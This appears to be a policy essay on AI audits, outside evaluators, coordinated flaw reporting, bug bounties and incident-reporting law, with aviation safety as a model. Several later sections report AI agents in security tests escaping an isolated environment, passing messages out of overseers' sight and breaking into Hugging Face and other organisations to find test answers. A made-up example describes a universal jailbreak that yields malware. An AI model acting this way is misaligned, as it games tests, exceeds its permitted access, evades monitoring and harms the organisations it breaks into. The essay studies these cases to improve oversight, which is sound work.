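Governments also use AI in their own work, which makes them deployers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Unlike chatbot users, people who claim state benefits cannot switch to another provider if they distrust the system.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system used in official decisions. It would record the system's purpose, how the agency evaluates and monitors it, and which version was in use at any time. He also wants a rule for deciding when an update changes the system enough to count as a change of policy, which the agency would have to justify through the usual legal process.

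A benefits agency might use a model to look for signs of fraud in 500,000 claims a year. If the model flags 6% of claims instead of 4% after an update, another 10,000 people face an investigation each year, although no official has decided to make the rules stricter. Without a record of versions, a claimant's lawyer might not discover that anything had changed.

An audit unit inside the agency is the natural choice to keep the dossier and test each update before it takes effect, because its staff know the system and can see the claims. But they work for the officials who chose the model and may have promised that it would save money.

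An inspector general is in a better position to judge the results. Most large federal agencies have one, who investigates the agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector general could take a random sample of claims, have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the model's answers, and compare their decisions with those answers. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records but cannot order it to change a system. Their jobs are also not fully secure, as President Trump showed by dismissing about 17 of them in January 2025.

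A central reviewer could notice that several agencies were using the same faulty model, which no single agency's auditor would see. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, already compiles the inventory. But it has told agencies to adopt AI faster, so it has a reason to overlook signs that they are moving too fast. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, does not have that conflict.

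No central office could examine every use of AI closely. If each audit took two people two months, the 445 high-impact uses would occupy about 150 full-time staff for a year. Auditing a random selection each year would be more practical, and the central reviewer could use the results to judge how well the agencies' own audit units work.

The quality of these audits would matter even more if courts adopted another of Caputo's proposals, "deference to audit". Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One audit could support many decisions, so oversight would cost less than reviewing every case in detail.

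If the agency's own unit did the audit, though, a court that deferred to the audit would be relying on a first party, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. Judges should give more weight to an audit that an inspector general or outside body has tested. Even a sound audit of the whole system cannot show that the system treated a particular person correctly. If the benefits model were right 99% of the time, it would still be wrong about 5,000 claims a year, and each of those claimants would need a way to challenge the decision.

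## Researchers, journalists, civil society and users as evaluators

University researchers, journalists, advocacy groups and ordinary users can test a public AI system without an invitation, decide what to look for, and publish what they find without the developer's consent. But they usually have little access, money or legal protection, and nobody is required to read their reports.

### What outsiders add

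ProPublica could compare COMPAS's errors by race because no client had set the scope of its work. A hired auditor might have agreed to test only the tool's overall accuracy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case in which outside researchers tested LinkedIn's recruiter search tool for gender and racial bias, and their findings complemented the company's own evaluations.

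Outsiders also know people and places that a company's staff do not. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, estimates that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in so many languages that the companies probably lack testers fluent in all of them (Longpre, 2025, in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*). A tenants' group might notice that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction in one city because some members missed it after relying on the answer.

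Evaluators who are independent of the company can also publish more easily. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence because METR had obtained it inside the company. A newspaper that tests the public product sees nothing confidential, so it has no need to submit its findings for redaction.

### What they lack

Outsiders usually have only black-box access, so they need many prompts to find a rare fault. Catching a one-in-100,000 fault takes about 300,000 prompts, which would cost $3,000 at one cent each. A small charity might afford that, but reading the answers at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours, so the charity would need a program to grade them and someone to check the program.

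The law is a second obstacle. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a company can end a study by closing the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that this implicit threat discourages safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

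The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. That policy may not protect someone who studies whether a chatbot gives racist advice, because this is not clearly security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for companies, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

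Outsiders who find a flaw may not know where to report it. According to Longpre, they tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before somebody else does. An email may go unanswered, and attackers learn about the flaw from a post at the same time as the developer does.

### The proposal for coordinated reports

In *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), thirty-four experts in AI, security, law and policy propose that researchers use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules, that companies protect and reward those who do, and that a new centre pass each report to everyone it concerns.

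The table shows the main parts of a flaw report, as Longpre and Appel describe them in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, with a made-up example. In the example, a researcher has found a passage of text that makes chatbots from four companies ignore their safety rules and write working malware. Such text is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests or models.

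| Part of the report | Example entry | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The four models, with versions | To test the same system |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 | To find the conversation in the logs |
| Description and steps | The exact text, and the requests that followed it | To reproduce the fault |
| Frequency | Worked in 130 of 200 attempts on one model and 12 of 200 on another | To tell a reliable attack from an occasional lapse |
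| Policy violated | Each company's ban on writing malware | To see why the behaviour counts as a fault |
| Tags | Model names; "cybersecurity" | To sort the report and route it |

The frequency entry matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may answer the same request differently each time. One screenshot of a bad answer doesn't show whether the next person will get the same fault.

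The rules of engagement govern how researchers look for flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists doing no harm to users, protecting their privacy and reporting responsibly. The researcher in the example could generate malware on an isolated computer but not release it to see whether it worked.

In return, the company would offer a safe harbour, meaning it would take no legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that they had broken the rules. The proposal also covers account bans, which are a more immediate danger to most researchers than a lawsuit.

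Longpre and Appel also want companies to offer a reporting system rather than just an email address. People could use it to report flaws anonymously and talk to the company while it reproduces and fixes them. Companies would also extend their bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, to cover safety and trustworthiness problems.

### One jailbreak and several developers

Suppose the researcher sends the report to the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center. Its staff reproduce the jailbreak on the four named models and find that it also works on a fifth, which anyone can download. They send the report to all five developers, the website that hosts the downloadable model, and companies whose products rely on any of the five models.

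The tags could automate most of this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

The centre then sets a date for publication, perhaps 60 days away. Four developers add filters in time, and the fifth asks for another month. Agreeing would leave that developer's users exposed to a flaw they don't know about, while refusing would let attackers read about a flaw they can still exploit. The centre therefore needs staff who can judge whether the repair is really difficult, and it should not depend on the developers for its budget. Even then, publication will not protect everyone, because people who downloaded the fifth developer's model can keep using the old version.

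Software security already has bodies that coordinate flaw reports, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, but AI researchers often don't know about them. Without such a centre, the researcher in the example would have to contact every company separately and would probably never discover the fifth model. Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

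### Which parts companies have adopted

A group that includes several people who wrote the 2025 proposal has built part of the routing system. FLARE-AI is a public website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report.

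OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the site, but when it opened in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It also leaves out much of the centre's work because it has no staff to reproduce flaws or negotiate publication dates.

The existing reporting channels remain hard to combine. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 of them and found that only three allow anonymous reports. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Developers' forms usually cover only their own products, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose products have the same flaw.

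Safe harbour has made more progress on paper. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if someone else takes them to court. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

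The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot may therefore need protection from both the shop and the developer of the underlying model. Companies also cannot promise immunity from criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for a researcher who wants to report that a model produces it, so FLARE-AI refuses such reports and directs people to the authorities.

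A safe harbour also protects researchers less if the company alone decides who has acted in good faith. HackerOne advises that companies and researchers decide this together. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over the question in its bug bounty rules.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the 120 that did not. In total, about 54 companies, or one in five, offered a safe harbour.

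### What bounties pay for

Companies pay mainly for reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, ten mentioned model extraction (stealing a model by querying it), and nine of those accepted reports about it. For jailbreaks, the figure was only three of 11, and for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it was one of seven. Most public AI incidents, however, concern harmful or misleading content.

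The largest developers have since widened their programmes, with similar exceptions. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public bounty but sometimes invites researchers to look for them in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

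Anthropic's main bounty also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; Anthropic takes reports of those by email instead. A separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, covers universal jailbreaks of the systems with its stricter safeguards. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty but encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By the time that programme opened, Google had paid about $430,000 in total for flaws in its AI products. Longpre noted that it had paid about $12 million for flaws of all kinds in a single year.

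Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first argument is weaker, because a user who obtains working malware can attack other people. The second is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, since people could collect money for endless variations on the same trick, but neither argument justifies ignoring the reports.

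Even generous bounties would leave gaps, because the company decides which questions to pay for. For example, a researcher who wants to study whether a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people who write in Somali will probably need a grant instead.

### How cases reach public incident databases

When a company ignores a report, or the person harmed doesn't know where to send one, the case may still reach a public incident database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, finds cases by monitoring reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, both independent projects, accept submissions from the public. Editors at the AI Incident Database review each case, and the site ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more people to contribute.

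Most of the cases in the AI Incident Database have appeared in the news, so the harms it records depend largely on what journalists cover. Suppose that in one year AI is involved in ten scandals about fake videos of politicians and 1,000 wrongly refused loans. If journalists cover half of the scandals and one in 200 of the refusals, the database will contain five of each, and a reader might conclude that the two problems are equally common.

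Famous companies probably attract more coverage too. Piao and colleagues could link 320 of the database's 1,130 incidents to just 47 AI companies. Those companies also have many users, so the figure doesn't show how much of the concentration is due to journalists.

The databases also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

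Incident databases are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but not of how often. A developer can use them to check whether a product like the one it is planning has already failed elsewhere. But no one has to respond to an entry, and the person who was harmed may never hear from the company.

### A legal right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data that companies would prefer to keep private. Under Article 40, researchers at universities or similar organisations can ask a national regulator to approve a project on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health. These "vetted researchers" must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

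If the regulator approves the project, it requests the data from the company. The company can ask for the request to be changed if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to seek non-public data this way since October 2025. A separate rule covers public data, and non-profit groups can use it too. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

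Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". The Act has no category for chatbots, but Article 40 can apply to one that is part of a designated service, such as Grok on X. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine.

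OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But a designation that covered only search might not help researchers study the conversations in which people ask ChatGPT for medical or personal advice. Article 40 also does not cover the AI tools that hospitals and employers use internally, however much harm they do.

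### Who should decide what counts as a fault

Even with access to data, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. Suppose a chatbot for asylum seekers answers 97% of questions correctly. Its developer may regard that as a success, but if most of the errors concern appeal deadlines, its users may regard it as dangerous, because one wrong date can make them lose their case. They would want a separate limit on errors about deadlines.

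The argument for giving affected people a say in the criteria is that deciding which errors matter most and how many are acceptable involves judgements of value as well as fact. The developer gains from a loose standard while affected people are harmed by the errors, so the developer should not decide alone. Affected people may also know about harms that the developer has not considered.

Official guidance is broadly in line with this argument. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and advocacy groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance power over decisions.

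Companies seldom involve the people their AI systems affect. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI and asked most questions about one system each had helped to build. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%, so at most one in seven of the systems said to affect the public had any public involvement. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

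When companies did involve outsiders, they mostly asked them to try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. By then the company had usually decided what the system was for. Eight of the ten people interviewed said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had warned managers about risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared mainly about bad press.

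Three-quarters of the survey's respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may not represent the industry. The questions were about development, and companies might consult affected people more often after release. But the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to participation than most of their colleagues, since they had volunteered to discuss it further.

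Affected people can help evaluate an AI system even if, as critics object, they lack expertise and may not know how to calculate an error rate or design a fair test. The asylum seekers could decide that a wrong deadline is worse than an unhelpful answer, and statisticians could then design a test that measures how often the chatbot gives wrong deadlines. Experts should also explain the drawbacks of each choice, such as a chatbot refusing more questions because it has to be surer of its answers.

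Deciding who speaks for the people affected is harder. An advocacy group may represent its members or donors better than it represents everyone at risk, and people who volunteer for a panel often have more time and stronger opinions than those who don't. A public body could draw panel members at random from the affected group, pay them for their time and publish the reasons for their choices. Random selection is difficult when nobody has a list of the group, as with job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. An advocacy group may then be the best representative available.

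Participation also achieves little if the company can ignore the result. The panel could recommend to a regulator a limit on wrong deadlines, and the regulator would have to adopt it or explain publicly why it had not.

### Bad reports and dangerous ones

Easier reporting will also bring more bad reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month and 50 of them describe real, new faults. At 15 minutes each, staff spend 250 hours reading them, or five hours for every real fault. If people use AI to write 2,000 more reports, all worthless, the time rises to 15 hours per fault. A system like FLARE-AI could make this worse by sending each bad report to a dozen organisations that would each have to read it. A coordination centre that checked each report first would save most of that work.

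Security researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted expected large numbers of reports that differ by only a few words. They suggested that software should group reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies. A program could also rerun the steps in each report and set aside any report whose steps fail, as long as a person checked a sample of the rejected reports. Some companies already require researchers to disclose when they use AI to write a report.

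Strict filters would also exclude some serious faults. If a company required every fault to appear in half of all attempts, as OpenAI does for hijacked agents, it would reject a report of one that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that fault would occur about 1,000 times daily. The company would also reject most reports from ordinary users, who may see a fault once and not know how to repeat it. Companies could keep a simpler channel for users and look for patterns across many complaints, without expecting each complaint to prove a fault.

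Published flaws can also help attackers, so the proposal delays publication. The more organisations receive a report before then, the more likely it is to leak. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one did. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target, so FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it processes. Its design lets developers receive the full technical details while incident databases get only what is safe to publish.

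Keeping a flaw secret also puts users at risk, because they can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. If a researcher can find a jailbreak using only a public account, an attacker could too. The delay before publication therefore needs a fixed end, with extensions only for companies that can show they are working on a repair.

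## Who must report incidents, to whom, and who investigates

Researchers and journalists learn of many failures only if the company involved discloses them. Several laws require developers to report the worst incidents to a public body. Most of these duties apply only if someone has been hurt or something has been badly damaged, and as of December 2026 only two of the five main duties are in force.

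### Five reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two of the duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The other three are American state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 calculations to train, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. "Large" frontier developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have extra obligations.

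The state laws share almost the same definition of a reportable event, which they call a critical safety incident. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it can take four forms:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
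4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| Duty and status | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
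|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73; postponed to December 2027 or later | Developers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National regulator | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Nothing routinely |
| EU AI Act, Article 55; in force | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above; a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing routinely |
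| California, SB 53; in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by that office |
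| Illinois, SB 315; from January 2027 at the earliest | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reports go to the state, not directly to the public |

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the delayed rules. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if they are substantially modified later. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A private employer's hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and was never substantially modified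 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for as long as it was in use.

The delay happened partly because governments were unprepared. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to oversee the Act. In the other 18, a developer might not have known where to send a report.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

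New York and Illinois give developers less time to report incidents than California does. They can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Some of Illinois's requirements do not start until January 2028, and incident reporting may be among them.

### A break-out in which nobody was hurt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents obtained some private data, but nobody was injured.

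OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- Late May: an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
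- 11 July: the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. In each case, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a security test. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) three days later. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that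 two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

California officials told reporters that the OpenAI case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The first three forms of critical safety incident did not apply because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

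Only the fourth form could have applied, because it does not require any harm. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. But the law also requires that the model deceived the developer and that its behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that exchange messages through an unapproved channel may be hiding from their developer, or they may be using whatever works. The company has to make this judgement about itself within 15 days, and the ambiguity gives it a defensible reason not to report.

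New York's and Illinois's laws would not have required a report even if they had been in force, because they use the same definition, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied. Article 73 would not have applied either, because a general-purpose agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk system. Only the EU's duty for general-purpose models might have covered the case, because the code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on injury. If OpenAI's five days started when it made the connection on 20 July, it had until 25 July to tell the AI Office.

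### Disclosure without a duty

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these cases although California's law did not require it, and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days. These are good examples for supporters of voluntary disclosure, especially Anthropic's. Two of the organisations its models broke into might never have found out otherwise, so its announcement is much better evidence of candour than its accounts of faults that customers had already complained about.

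But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had gone public. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face, which by then was already reconstructing the attack. A company would have been under less pressure if no victim had been searching for it and no rival's announcement had prompted it. Companies' standing promises are also vague. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company did say it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety.

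In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert says the change might also hold back competitors, which may be less able to afford such safeguards.

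That may be true, but the proposal would correct a weakness. Companies that must report incidents but don't have to monitor for them have an incentive not to look. Reporting deadlines generally run from the day a developer discovers an incident. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's April case, the company would not have been late, because it didn't know about the case until July.

In November, after consulting outside experts, California's Government Operations Agency recommended more incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments. The agency's recommendations have not yet changed SB 53's definition.

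### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission was discussing the break-outs with both companies by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, so the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced this in October. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the inquiries the first test of the Act's enforcement.

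The Commission also wants to know whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it was still assessing the companies' replies on 4 December but may open formal investigations in December or January. It could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents ran mainly on an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to test inside one.

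The Commission has two replies: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, also took part in the intrusion, and the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The second argument matters more because it would still work if only a prototype had escaped. It is also less certain because a court would have to decide how a duty to assess risks from development fits with an exemption for development. If the Commission loses, a developer might not be accountable under this Act for an unreleased agent that breaks into a hospital, even though it could be accountable in Europe for a chatbot's mistakes.

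### When several organisations each know a part

Anthropic's cases involved at least five organisations: Anthropic, which supplied the models; an outside company, whose test environment was involved; and three others, which owned the systems that the models entered. Anthropic could see what its models had done but did not know at first that the targets were real. Two of the three system owners did not notice the intrusions. Nobody knew everything that had happened until Anthropic compared its transcripts with real-world events.

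The state laws require only the developer to report. This is simple, but it fails when someone else has the evidence. When agents attacked real targets during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, the institute had the evidence, but it is not a frontier developer. A deployer that lost control of a developer's model would also have evidence but no duty under these laws to report it.

European law divides the duty to report an incident between the organization that uses an AI system and the companies that supply it. Suppose a hospital's language model drafts a discharge letter with the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the patient dies, and Article 73 of the AI Act already applies to the tool. The hospital, as the deployer, has to inform the company that sold the tool, and then the authorities. The seller has ten days to report the death to the national regulator. If the seller built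 the tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company may have to report separately to the AI Office.

One death could therefore produce three notices to two authorities. If forty hospitals had the same problem, a regulator that counted notices would greatly overestimate the number of separate faults, while one that saw only a single case might dismiss it as a clerical error. European law already limits some of this duplication. The AI Act, for example, requires only reports of fundamental-rights breaches for medical devices, because the rules on devices already cover injuries. Under the July changes, the AI Office will receive the reports about systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

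Incident reports still need to be connected across tools that different companies build on the same model. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template, which would help if every report named the model and its version. A shared case number would also let the hospital, the seller and the model's developer each add what they know to one file.

California's SB 53 would not require anyone to report the patient's death, because the developer had not lost control of its model and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The state laws therefore leave out most ordinary harm from AI, as well as break-outs in which nobody is hurt. Other rules, such as those on medical devices or malpractice, may cover the death, but reports under those rules don't go to anyone who monitors the model.

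### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws that require reports only of injuries leave out near misses, which are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. If one break-out in 50 injures somebody, a year with 30 break-outs has about a 55% chance of passing without an injury (0.98^30). A regulator that receives only injury reports would then not learn of any of the 30.

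OpenAI's alert of 27 June was a warning of this kind. If the company had been required to report it within 15 days, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion. The earlier report might have prevented the intrusion, but only if the agency had understood it and asked OpenAI to stop the test. OpenAI's staff had looked at the alert and let the test continue.

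Opponents of mandatory near-miss reporting can fairly object that it would produce too many reports, because agents constantly try things they shouldn't and most attempts fail at the first barrier. A company might also keep fewer records so that it had less to report. There would be fewer reports if developers had to report only when an agent reached a network or system that its operators had meant to keep closed to it. That rule would have covered OpenAI's May and June events but not thousands of failed attempts. OpenAI's proposed definition might have excluded both events, since it concerns other organisations' systems and the agents had not yet broken into any.

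Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, which could lead to harm. It has an entry for the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the monitor relies on news reports, so it can include a near miss only after somebody has made it public.

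### How aviation learns from mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

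The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA funds it, but NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding them to a public database. If several reports point to the same danger, NASA sends out an alert.

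The FAA will generally not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It has been fully separate from the FAA's parent department since 1975. This independence matters because a crash may be partly the regulator's fault, as the 737 MAX crashes were, and the FAA would find it hard to judge its own work. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. Manufacturers' engineers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they do not write the conclusions. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being frank.

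The NTSB's influence comes from its recommendations. When it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to answer in writing. The department can refuse, but it has to give its reasons publicly, so people can go back to them if there is another crash.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, raised the idea of a public registry of AI incidents. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* compares the registry to the systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals. A registry would be easier to copy than the conditions that make aviation's system work.

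Confidentiality is the hardest part of aviation's reporting system to copy for AI. A report from an unnamed pilot could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of people. If only three companies run a particular hacking test and one of them anonymously reports a break-out, readers have a one-in-three chance of guessing which company it was, and any technical detail would improve their odds. Removing that detail would help protect the company, but its competitors would learn little from the report.

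Pilots who report incidents fear losing their licences, and the FAA can promise that they will keep them. AI companies worry instead about lawsuits, customers and rivals, and no single regulator can protect them from all three. Individual engineers mostly fear their employer, so a confidential reporting channel for staff would depend on laws that protect employees who use it.

Yet AI developers can learn from one another, just as TWA could have learned from the warning United gave its pilots. Anthropic started looking for cases because OpenAI had described what went wrong, and it found three within about a day. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running the same kind of test.

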